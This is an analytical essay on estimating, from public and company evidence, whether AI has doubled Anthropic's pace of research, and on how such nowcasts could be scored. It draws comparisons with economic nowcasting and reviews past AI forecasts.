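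Even so, the condition about AI is easier to satisfy than the condition about pace. It only has to be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and a share of 50% might be enough. An analyst might give a 45% chance to a doubling, 90% to a substantial contribution from AI and 80% to further acceleration. If these are independent, the chance that Anthropic has met all three conditions through observed progress is about 32%.

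For AI to have doubled Anthropic's pace, Anthropic must be progressing twice as fast as it would without AI, which could be much more demanding than progressing twice as fast as before. Suppose the pace is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have been 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18 times the old rate, so AI has multiplied it by only 1.6. For AI to double the pace, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate. With METR's range, the chance of that is roughly 10%. This calculation assumes that the effects of AI and other causes add up, which may be wrong if AI makes new employees more productive.

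*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She argues that METR found roughly a doubling and attributed most of it to AI, which is what the policy describes. This reading is reasonable because the policy allows expected progress to count, and Anthropic made its own determination four days later. The argument is less convincing as evidence that the doubling had already happened, because with an estimate of "around two", the true figure is about as likely to be below two as above it. Cotra's conclusion is also another interpretation of METR's evidence, not a second measurement.

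### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

Cotra argues that AI must be speeding up human researchers by far more than a factor of two. AI capabilities depend on training compute and on better algorithms, which let a company get more from the same compute. If training compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double.

Let *a* be the usual growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and *c* the growth rate of training compute, both on a logarithmic scale. Overall progress is *a* + *c*. To double it while *c* stays the same, algorithmic progress must rise to 2*a* + *c*, which is faster than before by a factor of

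2 + *c* / *a*.

If algorithms and compute usually contribute equally, this factor is 3. If algorithms contribute twice as much as compute, it is 2.5. Cotra gives a range of about 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute are about equally important, using a standard economic formula in which

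algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.5 × experimental compute^0.5.

If experimental compute grows no faster than before, effective labour must increase by the square of the improvement, so an improvement of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Maintaining the faster pace requires still more, because the company uses up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra roughly estimates the present speed-up at tenfold, meaning that researchers would do everything ten times faster, including thinking and reading. This is more useful than having ten times as many people.

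This result is very sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. The table assumes that algorithms and training compute usually contribute equally, and that AI causes the whole acceleration by speeding up labour. It leaves out the extra labour needed as ideas get harder to find.

| Overall pace | Labour has 70% of the weight | Labour has 50% | Labour has 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2 times | 2.6 times | 4.8 times |
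| 2 times | 4.8 times | 9 times | 39 times |
| 3 times | 10 times | 25 times | Over 200 times |

Under these assumptions, Cotra is right that labour must speed up by more than overall progress. The figure of ten is much less well supported, because METR's range for the overall pace and plausible weights for labour allow anything from about 2 to more than 200. The highest values are hard to believe, which is a reason to doubt the combinations of pace and weight that produce them.

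The formula may also leave out some of what AI does. If AI chooses better experiments or makes them run more efficiently, the company gets more from its experimental compute, and a smaller speed-up of labour would be enough to double progress. But the formula assumes that extra labour can always make up for a lack of compute. If researchers often have to wait for a training run, even a very large speed-up of their other work might not double progress.

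Staff reports add little support for Cotra's figure of 10, although they are close to it. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees reported an average speed-up of about 12 times from their best internal model. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR had warned in its May review that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Employees may also think mainly of tasks where AI helps most.

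*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offers a stricter test. A fourfold speed-up means that Anthropic would be equally happy to swap all AI assistance for technical staff who could do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood judged such a speed-up very unlikely at the time. That judgment was about earlier in 2026, so it doesn't rule out a larger speed-up in October. But anyone who finds a fourfold speed-up unbelievable should also doubt that AI has doubled overall progress, unless AI helps in some way other than speeding up labour.

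Cotra also argues that the acceleration could compound, and that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. That is sooner than most outside researchers' projections, including *AI 2027*. METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. The extrapolation depends on how large the current speed-up is, what caused it and whether it lasts, so it is much less certain than the estimate that Anthropic has sped up.

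### Measuring automated research more directly

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that AI coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' output if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. All the economic models Kwa tried gave this result, but others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion. If agents write longer or less useful code, the gain could be smaller. Even doubling each researcher's output would not by itself meet Anthropic's threshold, because the policy distinguishes productivity from the pace of progress.

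Forecasts made before METR's assessment also show how uncertain informed observers were. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That forecast was far too low if METR's central estimate is right, but close if the true figure is at the bottom of METR's range.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three regular measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic published its own current figures and plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to its systems. METR, an independent evaluator, had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part of the work before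 METR reached a conclusion.

The share of research done by AI is the most relevant of these measures, but an analyst can't convert it directly into a pace of progress. Suppose a project takes ten days, five for programming and five for waiting on a training run. If AI does all the programming instantly, it has taken over all the staff's work, but the project is only twice as fast. If the training run takes nine of the ten days, the project is only 11% faster. To use this measure in a nowcast, the analyst would also need to know how long projects take from idea to result and how much of that time researchers spend waiting for compute. Falling project times would be more direct evidence of acceleration than a rising share of AI-written code, if the projects remained equally ambitious.

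## Testing a nowcast when the truth is never published

The estimates of the probability that Anthropic had doubled its pace of progress ranged from 8% to 50%. Readers need a track record to know how far to trust such numbers. When a method gives a 40% chance of a crossing, a crossing should turn out to have happened in about 40% of those cases. Economists build this record by comparing old nowcasts with official figures. AI analysts can copy most of that procedure, but they have no official figures to compare their nowcasts with.

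### Replaying the past

Economists test a nowcasting model by running it on the data as it was available on a past date and comparing the result with the figure the government published later. They then repeat this for the next date. Using today's revised data would give the model information that nobody had at the time.

In *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*, Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023) replayed a dynamic factor model of US growth from the second quarter of 2006 onwards. For each quarter, they began a month before it started and stopped the day before BEA published its first GDP figure. They updated the estimate every Friday and re-estimated the model's parameters once a quarter. The table gives the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared misses, with each miss measured in percentage points.

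| Time of the estimate | 2006 to 2019 | Late 2020 to early 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Two months before BEA's first figure | 2.2 | 8.0 |
| One month before | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| One day before | 1.3 | 7.7 |

A mean squared error of 1.3 corresponds to a typical miss of about 1.1 points, and 7.7 to about 2.8 points. Before the pandemic, each month of extra data improved the estimate. Afterwards, the last month of data made it slightly worse. The later period has only ten quarters, though, and one of them, the first quarter of 2022, accounts for about 40% of its error. The nowcast for that quarter was 4.1% growth, and BEA's first figure was −1.4%.

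Even a careful replay benefits from hindsight. Almuzara and colleagues restored the old data, but they designed the model after the pandemic and gave it a component that is active only from March to September 2020. They call their results "historical reconstructions" because the techniques are newer than most of the quarters they cover. An analyst replaying 2024's AI data today would already know that reasoning models were about to arrive. The only complete protection against hindsight is to publish nowcasts before the outcome is known, as the teams estimating German hospital admissions did.

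### Scoring intervals and probabilities

Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a method's intervals, which should be 95% for well-calibrated 95% intervals. Coverage is easy to understand, but an average can hide failures at critical times. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) examined about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams. During the growth phases of three large waves, the 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes. The CDC stopped posting the case forecasts in December 2021 after repeated failures of this kind.

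An analyst could also achieve good coverage with intervals too wide to be useful. A proper score guards against this and other kinds of gaming. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) explains that a proper score gives forecasters no reason to report anything except what they believe. One example is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Using the probability itself as the score is tempting but improper. The table shows the average score that an analyst who believes there is a 70% chance of a crossing can expect from reporting different probabilities. Higher is better in both columns.

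| Reported chance | Logarithmic score | Probability itself |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | −0.61 | 0.58 |
| 90% | −0.76 | 0.66 |
| 99% | −1.39 | 0.70 |

The logarithmic score is best for the honest answer, while the improper score rewards exaggeration.

For intervals, Bracher and colleagues describe a proper score that adds a penalty for missing to the interval's width:

score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) × *m*.

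Here *l* and *u* are the ends of the interval, and *m* is how far the outcome falls outside it, or zero if it falls inside. The share of outcomes the interval should miss is *α*, so a 90% interval has an *α* of 0.1. Lower scores are better. Suppose a new model scores 162 on a capability index. An analyst whose 90% interval was 155 to 159 gets 4 + 20 × 3 = 64, while one whose interval was 150 to 166 gets 16.

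### Substitutes for a final figure

Even GDP has no single true value to test a nowcast against. The error of Almuzara and colleagues' final pre-pandemic nowcasts rises from 1.3 to 2.1 when it is measured against BEA's third estimate instead of its first. But economists can choose which estimate to use before the test begins, and they know what day it will be published. No one publishes the date when AI crossed a capability threshold, so an analyst has to find a substitute.

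A later evaluation can sometimes establish what a once-secret model could do. The company would have to keep the original version and let testers run it, because the released version has usually had more training. Later testers may also have better elicitation tools, and each improvement could make the estimated crossing date earlier. Correcting errors in old tests can also change the estimate. While testing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that it had marked some successful answers wrong on Cybench, the set of hacking exercises. Anthropic also found a bug that limited models to a fifth of the text they could handle in some of its research tests, and it reran those tests for Claude Opus 4.6.

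Outsiders may instead get access to company records, as METR did at Anthropic. Records can date a test or a first use precisely, but they contain only what the company chose to measure, and early entries may be wrong. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some of Anthropic's staff thought the model had made major research contributions on its own. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real, but smaller than they had first seemed or of a different kind. An auditor who read only the early reports could have dated the threshold crossing too early.

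The public may also have no way to check what the records show. Anthropic's most direct reason for thinking that AI had not caused Mythos Preview's unusually large gains came from interviews with the people who made the advances. It shared more details with outside reviewers but withheld them from the public because they would reveal its research.

A panel of experts could also date AI threshold crossings a year or two later, much as the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private organisation, dates US recessions after the fact. According to the New York Fed, the Bureau dated the COVID-19 recession from a peak in February 2020 to a low point in April. The AI panel's dates would be less secure, because companies would have to supply much of the evidence that economists get from public statistics. Experts who had seen the nowcast might also lean towards it, which would make it look better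 than it was. The panel should therefore work without seeing the nowcast, and should be free to answer that the evidence does not settle the date.

### A test that could start now

Some of what a nowcast estimates eventually becomes public. Each month, using only public data, an analyst could publish two predictions about each leading company's next major release. The first would give the model's capability-index score, with a 90% interval, and the second would give the date when staff first used the model, including the chance that they are already using it. The company's later disclosures would settle both predictions.

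For example, on March 15, 2026, an analyst could have estimated the chance that Anthropic's staff were already using a more capable model than Claude Opus 4.6. The April 7 system card for Claude Mythos Preview showed that they were, since internal use had begun on February 24. An estimate of 80% would have received a logarithmic score of −0.22, and an estimate of 30% would have received −1.20. This directly tests the release-lag step, which matters because that step raised the invented estimate from 22% to 92%.

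The analyst should also score a simple rule for comparison, such as extending the recent trend and repeating the company's last known lag, because elaborate methods don't always beat simple ones. Lopez and colleagues compared COVID-19 forecasts with a baseline whose central prediction repeated the latest week's count. Only seven of the teams' models beat that baseline at the state level.

Building a track record would take time. Suppose an analyst's 90% intervals contain only 70% of outcomes. After 20 independent releases, a rule that rejects the method if 15 or fewer outcomes fall inside the intervals would catch the problem about 76% of the time and wrongly reject a sound method about 4% of the time. Twenty major releases could take a year or more, and repeated monthly predictions of the same release add little more evidence than a single prediction.

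If a company doesn't disclose when internal use began, the analyst can use the earliest dated sign of the model instead, as with the release lags. If a company never releases or describes a model, both predictions would remain unsettled indefinitely. The analyst should report how many predictions are unsettled, because leaving them out would make the method look better on the models that are hardest to observe.

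### How past AI forecasts turned out

The most relevant published backtest is in a forecasting paper that Apollo Research released in February 2025. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six ways to predict the best score on a benchmark, each using either release date or the amount of training computation. Two methods predicted the score directly. The other four first predicted a measure of general ability, either the model's Chatbot Arena rating or "PC-1", a single number that summarises its results on other benchmarks.

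Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the next group's scores, then added that group to the data and repeated. The table shows the typical error (the root mean squared error) for the best models, in percentage points.

| Measure of general ability | Starting from release date | Starting from training computation |
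|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

In the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues, the method using release dates and PC-1 did best. But for their forecasts they chose release dates and Chatbot Arena ratings, which were public for almost all frontier models. Some of the test periods covered only two months, so the backtest gave little evidence about predictions a year ahead.

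Those longer predictions can now be checked. Epoch AI reported the best scores at the end of 2025 in its review of a separate survey, in which 421 people forecast AI progress for that year. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, the starting code scores 0 and a score of 1 matches human experts.

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, basic set-up | Pimpale and colleagues, best set-up | Survey median | Result |
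|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |

For the best-set-up agents, the forecast was six points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The RE-Bench forecast was also far too low, although that result covers only five of the seven problems. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their estimates might be too conservative, because they had fitted almost all of them to models from before reasoning models became common.

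They also predicted when AI would reach particular scores, which is closer to estimating when a threshold was crossed. Their central estimate for expert level on RE-Bench was December 2026, about a year too late, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, almost eight years, which made it hard to prove wrong. They predicted a score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified in about March 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview's published score in April was 93.9%. Their interval for a score of 90% on Cybench began in April 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, had already solved every exercise that Anthropic ran. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 exercises, so even this apparent miss depends on how the model would have done on the other five.

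The survey's median forecasts were close on some other benchmarks too, such as FrontierMath, where the median was 40% and the result 40.7%. But the forecasters didn't all start from the same reference scores. The survey's organisers updated these several weeks after opening it, when OpenAI's o3 had raised the best SWE-bench Verified result from 55% to 71.7%. Epoch AI also revised an outcome after publishing its review, raising the final score on OSWorld, a test of computer use, from 66.3% to 72.6%.

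The survey's questions about safety thresholds, which are the most relevant to a crossing, included whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during 2025.

| Area | Change in rating | Median chance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
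| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

On the three questions with an answer, the median forecasts have an average logarithmic score of −0.72, slightly worse than the −0.69 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to show that the forecasters lack skill, but these results give no reason to assume that people who forecast benchmarks well can also forecast thresholds.

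The answers are also only proxies for the truth. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence, so the "yes" on weapons may only reflect caution. The persuasion question could no longer be answered after OpenAI rewrote its framework. Epoch AI suggests that many forecasters overestimated how reluctant companies would be to report dangerous abilities. A forecaster who estimated capability perfectly could therefore still have scored badly by misjudging what OpenAI would announce.

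Anthropic has come closest to a true vintage replay. For Mythos Preview, it refitted its internal capability index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. Anthropic concluded that progress had sped up, with recent growth between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where it placed the break. Such a replay can catch a method that constantly raises false alarms, but it can't establish when a model crossed a threshold. Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's replay because most of the benchmarks are private.

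### When old patterns break

A nowcast that has been accurate in normal times may become inaccurate when conditions change suddenly. The New York Fed suspended its nowcast in September 2021, blaming the pandemic and "the consequent volatility in the data", according to a Reuters column by McGeever. The bank brought back a redesigned version two years later.

Even the redesigned model made large errors in a replay of spring 2020. On April 3, its estimate of annualised growth for the second quarter was −2.2%. In early May, after figures showed that US employers had cut about 20 million jobs in a month, the estimate fell to −143.1%, which is impossible because an economy can't shrink by more than 100%. The final estimate of about −36.6% was much closer to BEA's first figure of −32.9%. But the 68% interval was by then only 2.8 points wide, so if it was centred on the estimate, it didn't include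 BEA's figure.

Gold imports caused a different problem for GDPNow in early 2025. Owners were moving gold into US vaults before possible tariffs, and monthly gold imports rose from $13.2 billion in December to $32.6 billion in January. BEA doesn't count such transfers as a loss of US production, but GDPNow treated the gold like any other import. On February 28, its estimate of first-quarter growth fell from 2.3% to −1.5%, the Atlanta Fed reports. The trade data released that day did not list gold separately, so the Atlanta Fed's economists could only suspect that gold was the cause until a fuller report came out on March 6. They then published a version without gold alongside the standard one.

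The standard version's final estimate was −2.7% and the adjusted version's was −1.5%, while BEA's first estimate was −0.3%. *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter* (Higgins, 2025) traces the largest remaining error to business inventories. In both versions, inventories added 0.30 percentage points to growth, but BEA's figure was 2.25 points, partly because BEA had made its own adjustment to the March data.

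The repair also affects GDPNow's track record. Higgins gives an average final error of 0.65 points since 2021, compared with 0.51 before the pandemic. The 0.65 figure uses the gold-adjusted version for early 2025. With the version standard at the time, it would be about 0.72. Anyone keeping a record of AI nowcasts should score the estimates they published, even if they have since fixed a fault in them.

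A new training method could make an AI nowcast unreliable, much as the pandemic did to the New York Fed's. The spread of reasoning models probably explains why some forecasts for early 2026 were too low. A nowcast could also be too low if companies start holding back their best models. Public scores would then rise more slowly than actual capabilities, and a nowcast fitted to earlier years wouldn't account for the difference.

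When developers optimise for the measured tests, the estimate can instead become too high, because an input moves while the quantity of interest doesn't. Gold misled GDPNow for much the same reason. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warns that material from the benchmark is increasingly getting into models' training data. According to The Decoder, three leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later reported that frontier models' scores on its public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. Some of that rise may be real progress. To find out how much, testers need new tasks kept private from developers.

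An AI nowcast could stay wrong without anyone being able to tell, because no true figure is ever published to check it against. The Atlanta Fed found the cause of its nowcast's error within a week and had an official growth figure two months later. Google Flu Trends drifted for far longer, but people could eventually see the error by comparing its estimates with the CDC's data.

### Two histories with the same public record

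Another problem would remain even if every pattern held. In one possible version of 2026, a company builds a model that crosses a biological threshold, while in another its best model falls just short.

| Month | History with a crossing | History without a crossing | What the public sees in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The company trains a large model that has the ability | The company trains a large model that lacks it | Nothing |
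| May | It keeps the model internal because of the danger | It keeps the model internal because of the running cost | Nothing |
| August | It releases a smaller, safer model | It releases the same smaller model | An index score of 157 |
| September | It publishes a short statement | It publishes the same statement | "We do not release every model we train" |

No attack or leak occurs in either history. Every benchmark score, release date and incident count is the same, so the public data *D* are equally probable in both:

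P(*D* | crossing) / P(*D* | no crossing) = 1.

The scores are the same in both histories, so by Bayes' rule they don't change the odds of a crossing. Analysts who start at 20% and 70% stay at those estimates. A more advanced statistical model can't help, because it would receive the same inputs in both histories and return the same outputs. Another hundred scores for the August model wouldn't help either, because they would also be the same in both histories.

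Predicting the next release can't settle this disagreement either. Two analysts who disagree only about what the company will keep internal would make the same predictions about its releases, so they would earn the same scores however many releases they waited for.

Real histories rarely match this closely for long. An employee might speak to a reporter, or a rival might release a model with the same ability. Such events are more likely in one history than in the other, so they change the odds. Until one occurs, the analyst's answer depends on assumptions about how often companies hide dangerous models, and the analyst should state those assumptions in the nowcast.

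Deliberate inspection could provide new evidence sooner. Suppose outside testers would find the ability 80% of the time if a model had it, and would wrongly report it 5% of the time if no model did. If the probability of a crossing started at 40%, a positive report would raise it to 91% and a negative one would lower it to 12%. The testers would have to examine the model from April, because they would write the same report in both histories if the company showed them only the August release.
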